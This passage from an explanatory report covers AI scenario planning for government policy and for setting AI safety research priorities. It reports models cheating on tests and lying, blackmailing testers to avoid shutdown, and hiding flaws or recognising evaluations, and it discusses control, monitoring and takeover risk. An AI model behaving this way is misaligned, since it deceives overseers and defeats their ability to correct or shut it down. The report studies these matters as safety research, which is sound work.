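| Uncertainty | All five scenarios | The three kept |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Distribution and access | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
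| Security | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Adoption | 1 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Labour displacement | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Global cooperation | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

Dropping scenarios reduced the variation in adoption the most. The department meant to treat adoption as uncertain, but it is high in all three remaining scenarios. Unless the department changed this when it rewrote them, a plan that relies on AI to shorten waiting lists would never be tested against a future in which hospitals barely use it. Hospitals could barely use even very capable AI, since they also need money, trained staff and regulators' approval.

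Open Frontier was also the scenario most relevant to dependence on suppliers. In it, a hospital could run a cheap open-weight model on its own computers, but criminals would have similar models to use in attacks on the hospital. In Slow Burn, a fall in the AI market bankrupts many start-ups, which would be a useful test for any hospital that had bought software from one.

The department's choice is defensible, since even the slowest British scenario has AI systems well beyond those of 2026, and three scenarios leave more time for detail than five. But a stress test is supposed to include uncomfortable futures, and for a department counting on AI, these include one where AI falls short of expectations. The department could have kept its three scenarios and added a version of Augmented Growth with low adoption.

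### Signposts and triggers

GO-Science also tells officials to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards. A signpost is an observable sign that they are moving towards a particular future. A trigger is a signpost with a set level at which officials have agreed to reconsider their plans.

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, planners would need to revise any scenario that assumed a long wait for very capable AI. By November 2026 there was new evidence on both.

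#### Software projects of several weeks

METR updated its time-horizon tests that month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, and software projects that last for weeks usually need both. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

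OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the company's agents on its own research work. It estimates that their success rate rises from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An eight-hour task is a tenth of two weeks' full-time work. The rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

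Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published figures in the same detail. His point is useful to anyone setting a trigger. According to OpenAI's figures, AI systems were nowhere near reliably completing several weeks of ordinary research work, though they may have been much closer on tidy, self-contained software tasks. RAND's trigger doesn't specify which kind of project counts or how often the system has to succeed.

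#### Half of AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on automated research. METR spent 11 weeks studying test scores, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

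METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That figure is AI's share of the speed-up, not the share of research that AI does. The same speed-up can also result from different amounts of automation. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half of all the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, or if it helped people do every task in half the time and did nothing alone. AI would have automated 50% of research in the first case, which is RAND's mark, and none in the second. METR found that people were still in control and mostly used AI as a research assistant, which is closer to the second case.

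Employees' own estimates are even harder to interpret. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said that, on average, it made them about 12 times as productive. That may be compatible with a doubling overall if other work limits progress. However, developers in one earlier trial believed AI had helped them when it had slowed them down.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety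 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that evaluators get this kind of access only at the companies' discretion. A ministry that tied its plans to RAND's trigger would therefore depend on what a company chose to reveal.

A law could require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development, as OpenAI thinks they should have to. Ministers could add these figures to the hypothetical reporting duty and let inspectors see the details that companies want to keep from competitors.

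#### Should a trigger be automatic?

Companies also set triggers for themselves, and people dispute those too. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic promised its own report on where it stood. In November, people with good access to the evidence were still discussing whether the early warning should have been triggered in July.

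Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems had already passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone had changed policy much. They would prefer governments to track several indicators together, including the cost of training runs, the effect of AI on productivity, and performance on tasks that matter for national security.

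This is sensible, because the right response will depend on circumstances that nobody can foresee. But a trigger is easy to ignore if nobody has to do anything when it is reached. A government could promise to hold a review within, say, a month after the agreed level is reached and to publish its conclusions, while leaving open what it would do.

### Which policies can wait?

Some policies need to be in place before the evidence is clear. The previous section gave the argument that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early. This is a good reason to have technical staff, tests and monitoring, which would be useful even if very capable AI arrived only in 2050. It is a much weaker reason for strict limits on developers, which could obstruct open-source work and defensive uses of AI every year until then.

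Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of each type of policy to the evidence that matters most for it.

| Type of policy | When to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously | Programmes take years, and stopping and starting them is expensive |
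| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure these effects and adjust their response |

The advice on workers still requires early preparation. A government can wait for job losses before it pays out more unemployment insurance, but building the payment system takes years of legislative and administrative work. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that if AI replaces workers very suddenly, retraining may not be enough because there may be few comparable jobs to move to. In the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, large job losses begin in 2029, so a British government would have to start on the legislation almost immediately to be ready.

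For security, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building tests too soon. They treat this argument about unequal harms cautiously elsewhere, but here they apply it to tests and monitoring, where it is strongest. The basic reporting duty belongs in this group because it would be useful in 2030 or 2050. A rule that halted development after every serious report would make sense only if the danger were close.

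Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the measures they recommend wouldn't be ready by then, and they advise starting immediately with the ones that governments can finish quickly.

### Other official uses

The OECD's four scenarios have reached other governments through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses them to describe how far AI could advance by 2030. The report also examines what could slow progress. It estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and that American power projects can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. It also estimates that chip production could support training runs with 100,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, while current growth would require only 10,000 times. It considers continued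 investment much less certain. An official looking for an early sign of the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario should therefore probably watch investment before chips.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's page on the report. It gives governments a shared range of possible futures, but they have to test their own policies against them.

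Finance ministries have good reason to test policies against AI scenarios, since tax revenue could fall after 2030 in both the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. HM Treasury was one of 13 British departments and agencies that contributed to GO-Science's scenario workshops, which shows interest but not that it tested a tax or spending plan. The Dallas Fed's chart came from a central bank, but it illustrates an argument about living standards and doesn't test a policy against its paths.

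The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, offers its scenarios to EU policymakers for stress testing, but they aren't an official EU exercise. Some of them already include policy responses. In one ending of the Plateau scenario, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers, and the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of the largest models. Including these responses makes the story more believable, but an official who wanted to test such a ban would first have to remove it from the scenario.

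### Do the exercises change decisions?

Published accounts give little evidence about whether these tests change policy. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the set is in regular demand, but it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the recommended exercises in detail but reports no effect on a decision. The health department's published case study ends with improved scenarios and doesn't identify which of the department's strategies failed the test.

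Civil servants often advise ministers in confidence, so the exercises may have had effects that nobody has published. But demand for workshops is weak evidence that they change policy, because people can enjoy a workshop and then keep their original plan. A department could provide better evidence with little effort by writing down its plan before the exercise and publishing what it changed afterwards. For the reporting duty, for example, anyone could compare the two drafts to see whether hospitals and banks had been added.

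## How do scenarios set priorities for AI safety research?

The head of a research team has limited staff and computing power, so she has to choose between projects. The most useful project depends on how hard it will be to make very capable AI systems safe, which nobody knows. Some researchers therefore use scenarios to ask what each project would achieve if making these systems safe turned out to be easy, hard or impossible.

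### Anthropic's three cases

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its scenarios differ only in the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Anthropic thought this could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and divided the range into three scenarios.

| Case | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic planned to do |
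|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely sufficient, and catastrophe is very unlikely | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce present harms, and perhaps help governments with job losses and shifts in power |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread them |
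| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and raise the alarm so that nobody builds such systems |

In the easier intermediate scenarios, Anthropic expected to make progress by improving existing methods. These were reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. In the harder intermediate scenarios, it considered mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what calculations a neural network performs, the most promising approach. If making AI safe was nearly hopeless, the company thought the world might need to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

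Anthropic wanted a portfolio because it didn't trust anyone's predictions about future systems, including its own. It also hoped that the same research would be useful in more than one case. Work on training methods could prevent a catastrophe in the intermediate case, and in the pessimistic case it would provide a warning if the methods kept failing. Better tests could show that a system was safe, or convince other people that it wasn't. The company expected to move staff and money between projects as it learned which case it was in.

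### The sum behind a portfolio

A team can compare lines of research with the expected-value rule, using projects in place of policies:

V(r) = P(optimistic) × E(r, optimistic) + P(intermediate) × E(r, intermediate) + P(pessimistic) × E(r, pessimistic).

Here r is the line of research and E is its effect, for example the number of percentage points by which it reduces the chance of catastrophe.

In an invented example, a team can work on training fixes or gather evidence of danger.

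| | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic | Value at 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Value at 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training fixes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Evidence of danger | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

At the first set of probabilities, the two lines of research tie. Moving a tenth of the probability from the optimistic to the pessimistic case puts evidence well ahead. With these effects, only the probability of the pessimistic case matters, because training fixes are one point better in each of the other two cases. Evidence wins whenever that probability is above 20%.

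In 2023, views inside Anthropic varied widely but averaged to roughly equal weight on all three cases. With equal weights, evidence scores 1.67 and training fixes score 1. Yet more of the company's work at the time targeted the easier cases, because people there thought extra effort would improve the odds most in them. The effect of research in each case can therefore matter as much as the case's probability, and it is just as hard to estimate.

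The 4 for evidence in the pessimistic case is especially doubtful, because evidence of danger prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the score in that case is 4 if governments and companies respond and zero if they don't. With scenario probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, evidence beats training fixes only if the chance of a response is above 58%. A team that thinks the chance is lower might do better to work on training fixes, or on making governments more likely to respond.

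The sum also doesn't produce a portfolio by itself. Taken literally, it tells the team to put everything into whichever line has the higher total. A mixture makes sense if each extra researcher on a project adds less than the one before. Suppose the effect of each line grows with the square root of its share of the staff. The best split is then

share of training fixes / share of evidence = (V of training fixes / V of evidence)².

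When the two lines of research tie, each gets half the staff. When training fixes score 1.1 and evidence scores 1.6, training fixes get 32% of the staff and evidence gets 68%. A small change in the probabilities now moves about a fifth of the staff instead of all of them, which is reassuring when the probabilities are guesses.

### Why good test results can be ambiguous

Ideally, a team would find out which scenario it is in and reassign people accordingly. But Anthropic acknowledged that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Evaluators would then face the same doubt as in the British scenario Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, where a system may be passing its tests only because it recognises that it is being tested.

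Suppose a hypothetical model has a 90% chance of passing a test in the optimistic case and a 60% chance in the intermediate case, where its flaws are real but visible. In the pessimistic case it also has a 90% chance, because it hides its flaws. If the three cases start with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, a pass changes them to 46%, 31% and 23%. The pass therefore makes the pessimistic case slightly more likely, and in the earlier example it would favour gathering evidence.

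If researchers can also inspect the model's internal workings, and this lowers the chance of a pass in the pessimistic case to 30%, then a pass reduces the probability of that case to 9%. Anthropic called interpretability a "big, risky bet" in 2023. It made the bet mainly because interpretability might be able to distinguish the two cases, though with great difficulty, while other approaches seemed almost unable to do so.

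### Which case does the evidence favour?

By 2026, Anthropic's researchers had much more evidence. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives the more hopeful account. In early 2025, Leike was nervous because models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on programming tests and lying. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he now thinks aged badly.

Anthropic's best overall measure is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, its models improved greatly between May and November 2025. Simple remedies often worked. For example, many earlier models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down, and a modest amount of new training data almost eliminated this kind of behaviour. Anthropic also found and removed training data that had made one model better at recognising tests.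 The model then recognised fewer tests and also misbehaved less. Leike concludes that awareness of testing explains only a small part of the improvement.

AI systems can now find some of these remedies themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods outperformed the researchers' methods and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten failures already had public tests, so the agents could tell when they were succeeding.

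Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, accepts that current models are mostly well aligned but still gives substantial weight to scenarios in which alignment is hard. He uses a scale from his Anthropic colleague Chris Olah that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of famous problems. Alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine if training away visible misbehaviour is enough. Hubinger thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, but is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, a mathematical problem unsolved for decades.

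He argues that researchers have so far met only easy versions of the problem. People can still read and judge what a model has done, but that won't work once its actions are too complicated to follow. The misaligned models researchers have caught were also easy to catch, and often wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning.

In early 2024, Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of three causes:

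| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent by itself | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a harmful character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | Happened in forms that are easy to detect |
| Long real-world tasks reward a model for gaining power and hiding its goals | 20–25% | Hardly tested yet, and still his greatest worry |

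The evidence had led him to lower his estimate for the cause he had always considered least likely. Developers had done little of the training that worried him most, such as teaching a model to run a business profitably for a long time, so the lack of recorded problems from it was not much comfort.

Leike is more optimistic, but he agrees with some of this. He calls present work alignment "on easy mode" and says that aligning superhuman systems is an unsolved problem. He is optimistic mainly because he thinks people don't have to solve that problem directly. In his view, they only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. People could still check its work, and it could work out how to align its successors.

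A reader objected that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Human scientists correct errors partly because different groups get different things wrong, but thousands of copies of Claude might all overlook the same flaw. The errors would also be hard to isolate, because researchers make small judgements throughout a project, from how to structure the code to what to plot. This seems a serious problem for Leike's plan, though using models from several companies would help if their errors were different enough.

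Another Anthropic plan from 2025, called Bumpers, is similarly hopeful. The post on Anthropic's alignment blog predicts that developers will "muddle through" without deeply understanding their systems, and that the outcome is still likely to be good. The plan assumes that developers can detect misalignment in early human-level systems. If Hubinger is right about how well future models will hide their goals, this assumption is the most likely to fail.

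Anthropic's official assessments don't settle which case it is in. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic clarified that two passages covered only risks from failures like those found in that model, not all future alignment risks. Its *Alignment* page also lists a report from October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. In the intermediate case, one would expect failures that people notice and can fix. Such failures are evidence against the optimistic case, but they are little evidence for or against the pessimistic one, where the important failures would be hidden.

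On balance, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours the easier cases for systems whose work people can check, but the three cases remain about as open as they were in 2023 for systems too advanced for that.

### Three ways to set priorities

#### Work where effort changes the outcome most

Anthropic expected safety research to have the most influence in the intermediate case, where alignment is difficult but possible. On this view, things will go well with little help if alignment is easy, and no technique will work if it is impossible.

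Both premises need qualifying. Developers can fail to apply an easy remedy, especially when they are in a hurry. Hubinger thinks failure is possible even in the steam-engine world and would be particularly embarrassing there. If making AI safe is impossible, safety techniques won't help, but research could still persuade people to stop developing it.

The argument also assumes that work for the middle case does no harm in the others. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to study the most advanced models, which meant building them, because some dangers might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Building such models is reasonable if alignment is fairly easy, but it adds to the danger if alignment is impossible. An investor can hold shares in two rival companies without either holding damaging the other, but a laboratory has to choose whether to build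 a model.

There is also a selection effect. If many groups estimate how hard alignment is and each is a little wrong, those that err towards optimism are the most likely to build the next system. A group can also rely on several convenient assumptions at once, such as moderately easy alignment, gradual progress, careful competitors and visible warnings. Even if each assumption is likely, it can be unlikely that all of them hold.

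Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's strategy in an October 2026 reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei argues that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and can do so far more effectively if it is at the frontier. He points out that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

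Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, dropping its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. But stopping is the action that matters most in the pessimistic case, so the change makes that part of the 2023 portfolio less convincing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is well suited to problems that are difficult but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

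#### Work on the worst case

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, starts with the hard cases. One researcher proposes a method for training an AI system, and another looks for any plausible situation in which the method would fail. If they find one, they change or drop the proposal, however unlikely the situation seems. A method that works in the worst case should also work in easier ones, so the researchers don't need to know which case is real.

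In the center's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief has tampered with the cameras. The system has detected that the diamond is gone, and its owners want it to tell them, but they can only reward answers that look right on the screen. Training might therefore produce a system that reports what it has detected, or one that reports what a person watching the screen would believe. Chen and colleagues cite this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, as one that is hard to supervise. No benchmark can settle it the way benchmarks settled their ten failures.

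The approach resembles maximin but is easier to defend, because a researcher who finds no method that works in the worst case has still learned where the difficulty lies. A minister who applies maximin, by contrast, has to accept some option, even a poor one.

Planning for the worst case assumes that people can identify it by thinking about it. Anthropic doubted this in 2023, warning that theorists could fix on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. For example, researchers long thought, on theoretical grounds, that neural networks might get stuck during training and fail to learn, but this mostly didn't happen. They were surprised, however, to find that tiny changes to an image could completely fool a trained network.

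A safety method that works against every imagined failure might be too slow or expensive for a company in a race to use. The company would then choose a faster or cheaper method, so the more robust one wouldn't help even in the easier scenarios.

Hubinger recommends working directly on the hard parts of alignment now, even though he also supports building automated researchers. He argues that automation will be gradual, so people will probably still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive. Making automated researchers trustworthy may also require solving some of those problems. People who haven't worked on them won't know what to ask the automated researchers or how to judge their answers, and an AI race may leave too little time for this work later.

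Hubinger's proposals include training small models to be misaligned in known ways, so that researchers can check whether their methods detect and correct the misalignment. These models are called model organisms, after biologists' laboratory animals. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a reader replied that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls. This argument assumes that developers will notice every failure and that none will be too severe to survive. Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working for current models, but he expected the problem to get substantially harder.

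Some writers use "worst case" to mean the worst outcome rather than the hardest technical problem. Lukas Gloor and Tobias Baumann give priority to preventing s-risks, which are futures of vast suffering. Gloor has argued for "fail-safe" measures, which would prevent the worst suffering even if alignment failed. The reasoning is again to multiply probability by severity. If a future of vast suffering were 100 times as bad as extinction, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would be worth as much as cutting the probability of extinction by 10 percentage points.

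The factor of 100 is invented, and no experiment could measure it, because it depends on how one weighs suffering against lost happiness. The probabilities are also very uncertain. The claim that a method for the worst case also covers the other cases doesn't hold here, since a system that could never cause mass suffering might still kill everyone.

#### Spread the effort

The remaining position is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to plan for only one case. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* takes this position on using weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. It argues that this plan will probably work in many possible worlds but by no means all, so it shouldn't be the only plan.

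Not knowing the probabilities is a weak reason to split research effort evenly, for the same reason that the equal-weights rule is unreliable. Diminishing returns are a better reason. If hundreds of people already work on training fixes and three work on a hard theoretical problem, the next person probably adds more by joining the three, even if training fixes are more important overall.

This argument applies much more to the field as a whole than to any one team. A theorist needn't divide her time equally among the three cases as long as other people cover the ones she neglects. A company that holds a portfolio can also excuse almost any decision by citing the case in which it makes sense. It could reduce this problem by stating in advance what evidence would make it move people from one line of research to another.

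Spreading effort across scenarios seems right for the field as a whole, but results from automated research suggest adjusting the balance. If AI systems can already fix failures that have good tests, people should probably spend more of their own time on failures without them.

### Short and long timelines

Priorities also depend on when very capable AI arrives. In another invented example, a theoretical project takes four years and is worth 10 if researchers finish it before dangerous systems arrive, while a monitoring project takes one year and is worth 3. If p is the chance that dangerous systems arrive after the first year but before the end of the fourth, the theoretical project is worth 10 × (1 − p), so it is the better choice if p is below 70%. If AI assistants could halve the time it takes, the theoretical project would be too late only if dangerous systems arrived within two years.

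Research for short timelines includes control, which means measures that make it hard for a misaligned system to do damage even if it tries. Hubinger regards control as a second line of defence that extends the period in which people can safely get useful research out of systems they don't fully trust. It works only up to some level of capability, so it gives other research more time but can't replace it.

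Many people revised their timelines in November 2026 after METR's report on faster research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's baseline now has AI research accelerating explosively in 2027, and Christiano sees a "material risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company may "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. These reports are second-hand, but they come from people with relevant knowledge. They would be a reason to prioritise research that produces useful results within months.

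Mowshowitz thinks people have changed their minds too much. He advises them to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for reaching 2029 with life looking mostly normal. A field that dropped every long project this year would be poorly prepared for the second case, and restarting a project can take longer than continuing it. With the invented values above, a researcher would need to be more than 70% confident of an early arrival before abandoning the theory.

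### Political will

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, set out Plans A to D for futures with progressively less political will to deal with misalignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his view that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. He writes that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try."

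Which research looks useful depends on how much political will there is. If an international agreement gave researchers years to work, they could pursue slow work on the theory of alignment, and governments would need ways to check that nobody was breaking the agreement. With little political will, the best projects would be measures that take little time or money, such as a company monitoring its own AI systems, because a company in a hurry might still adopt them.

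People can change the amount of political will but not the underlying difficulty of alignment, so efforts to persuade people can be compared with technical work. Suppose the risk is 7% with strong political will, as Greenblatt estimates, and 40% without it, a figure invented for this example. Raising the chance of strong will by five percentage points would reduce the overall risk by 1.65 points. If there is an 80% chance that political will is weak, a technical project that cut the risk in that case by two points would reduce the overall risk by 1.6 points. These results are so close that small changes in the guesses would reverse which option reduces risk more.

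Plan A is now also the title of a positive vision for AI published by the group behind *AI 2027*, as Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. That work is separate from Greenblatt's four plans of 2025.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher also compare strategies that need different amounts of cooperation. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* says they consider four scenarios and what each would need to end well. They prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which the world builds the ability to stop AI development and then uses it. According to the post, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways.

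The probabilities of a plan's conditions matter more than their number, though counting them is a useful start. If the conditions are independent, a plan that needs two things with a 30% chance each succeeds 9% of the time, while a plan that needs five things with an 80% chance each succeeds 33% of the time. Someone who doubts that rival governments would agree to a halt could therefore accept Barnett and Scher's list of conditions and still choose a different plan.

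### Comparing strategies across scenarios

Convergence Analysis's AI Clarity programme has proposed a more systematic way to make such comparisons. The proposal responds to the poor record of AI forecasts. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress found that forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, although another analysis, of different questions, was more favourable. In a later tournament on existential risks, AI experts and skilled forecasters debated for months without agreeing on the danger from AI. Convergence Analysis therefore wants researchers to test strategies in several possible futures and use the results to decide which forecasts would be worth having.

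The proposal's simplest example combines Anthropic's three cases with the economist Antonin Korinek's three timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The research in each cell below is an illustration and doesn't come from the proposal.

| | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
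| Optimistic | Misuse and bias in existing products | Effects on jobs and the balance of power | Emergency plans for the same effects |
| Intermediate | Reliability of existing systems | Interpretability and theory | Control and automated alignment research |
| Pessimistic | Basic theory of alignment | Evidence of danger and ways to verify a halt | Evidence of danger and a rapid halt |

Evidence of danger is useful in two of the pessimistic cells, whether AGI is near or far, while control matters mainly in one cell of the middle row. The value of each also depends on how likely its cells are, because one cell may be far more likely than several others together. A team can use the grid to draw up a short list of questions for forecasters. For example, a team choosing between theory and control needs to know how likely the five-year column is, but can ignore the difference between 20 years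 and business as usual for now.

Real strategies depend on more than two factors. Convergence Analysis reviews two ways to handle this. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each of their 14 factors, then used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. Four scenarios are manageable, but they are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, whose unreliability was the original problem. Clarke and colleagues instead mapped 26 factors that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, directly or through one another. A researcher can use the map to see which factor a project would change and what might follow, but a wrong link could mislead everyone who uses the map.

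Convergence Analysis proposes two kinds of description for judging a strategy within a scenario. A threat model describes a catastrophe and how it could come about, and a theory of victory describes how people could avoid one. Researchers have written far more about threats, but Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful because planning for one outcome is simpler than avoiding many. A good theory of victory should be plausible and help people decide what to do.

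A strategy should also keep reducing the danger over time. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the total risk over a century is about 63%. If that 1% instead shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total never exceeds about 18%. Control and monitoring are therefore a poor final goal if they only hold the yearly risk steady. They could still be the right place to start, since Convergence Analysis accepts that a less durable strategy might give people time to develop a better one.

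## Do scenarios improve people's judgement?

All the uses of scenarios described so far depend on people judging the future better after thinking through several versions of it. Businesses adopted the method without waiting for evidence that it has this effect. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of large American companies, said they used it, according to Phadnis et al. (2015). The same researchers looked for experiments on whether it changed managers' judgement and found only three, all with students.

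### Do people become less sure of themselves?

Two of those three experiments measured confidence, with opposite results. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) explains how both worked. Before and after a scenario exercise, students estimated the future value of something and gave a low and a high figure between which they were 90% sure the truth would fall. A wider second range meant that they had become less sure. Students became less confident in Paul Schoemaker's experiment, published in 1993, but more confident in Kuhn and Sniezek's, published in 1996, where they forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago.

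One possible reason comes from Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*. They noticed that confidence fell in studies where participants wrote their own scenarios and rose in studies where researchers provided them. People may take their own scenarios more seriously, but the studies also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess. If it is right, an official who helps write AI scenarios may become less confident, while a colleague who only reads them may become more confident.

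Widening a range improves it only if the first range was too narrow. People's first ranges usually are too narrow, as the next experiment shows, but Newby-Clark and colleagues list Schoemaker's study among those in which scenarios made no difference to accuracy.

### Best and worst cases beside a sales chart

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested the most familiar format, a best case and a worst case side by side. The participants were 68 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw charts of demand for six phones and tablets over the past 20 weeks, forecast the next week's demand, and divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the products.

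The researchers had made up the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units a week, so the right forecast was always 125. Some students saw only the charts, while the others also read two short scenarios for each product. For one phone, the good scenario described attractive features and positive reviews, and the bad one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

| Group | Students | Average forecast error | Expected sales from the production plan |
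|---|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 23 | 16.9 units | 665 units |
| Charts and mildly worded scenarios | 23 | 24.3 units | 628 units |
| Charts and strongly worded scenarios | 22 | 23.4 units | 643 units |

The scenarios made the forecasts about 40% worse and worsened the production plans too. A standard forecasting program given only the charts had an average error of 10.7 units.

The students seem to have relied on whichever scenario matched the latest week. People who forecast from a chart already give too much weight to the last point, and the scenarios gave the students a reason to do so. Demand for the phone with the supplier dispute had just fallen from 123 to 99. The researchers' statistical model of the answers implies a typical forecast of about 99 from students who saw only the chart, and about 92 from students who also read the scenarios. The second group could attribute the drop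 to the dispute, although the drop was noise.

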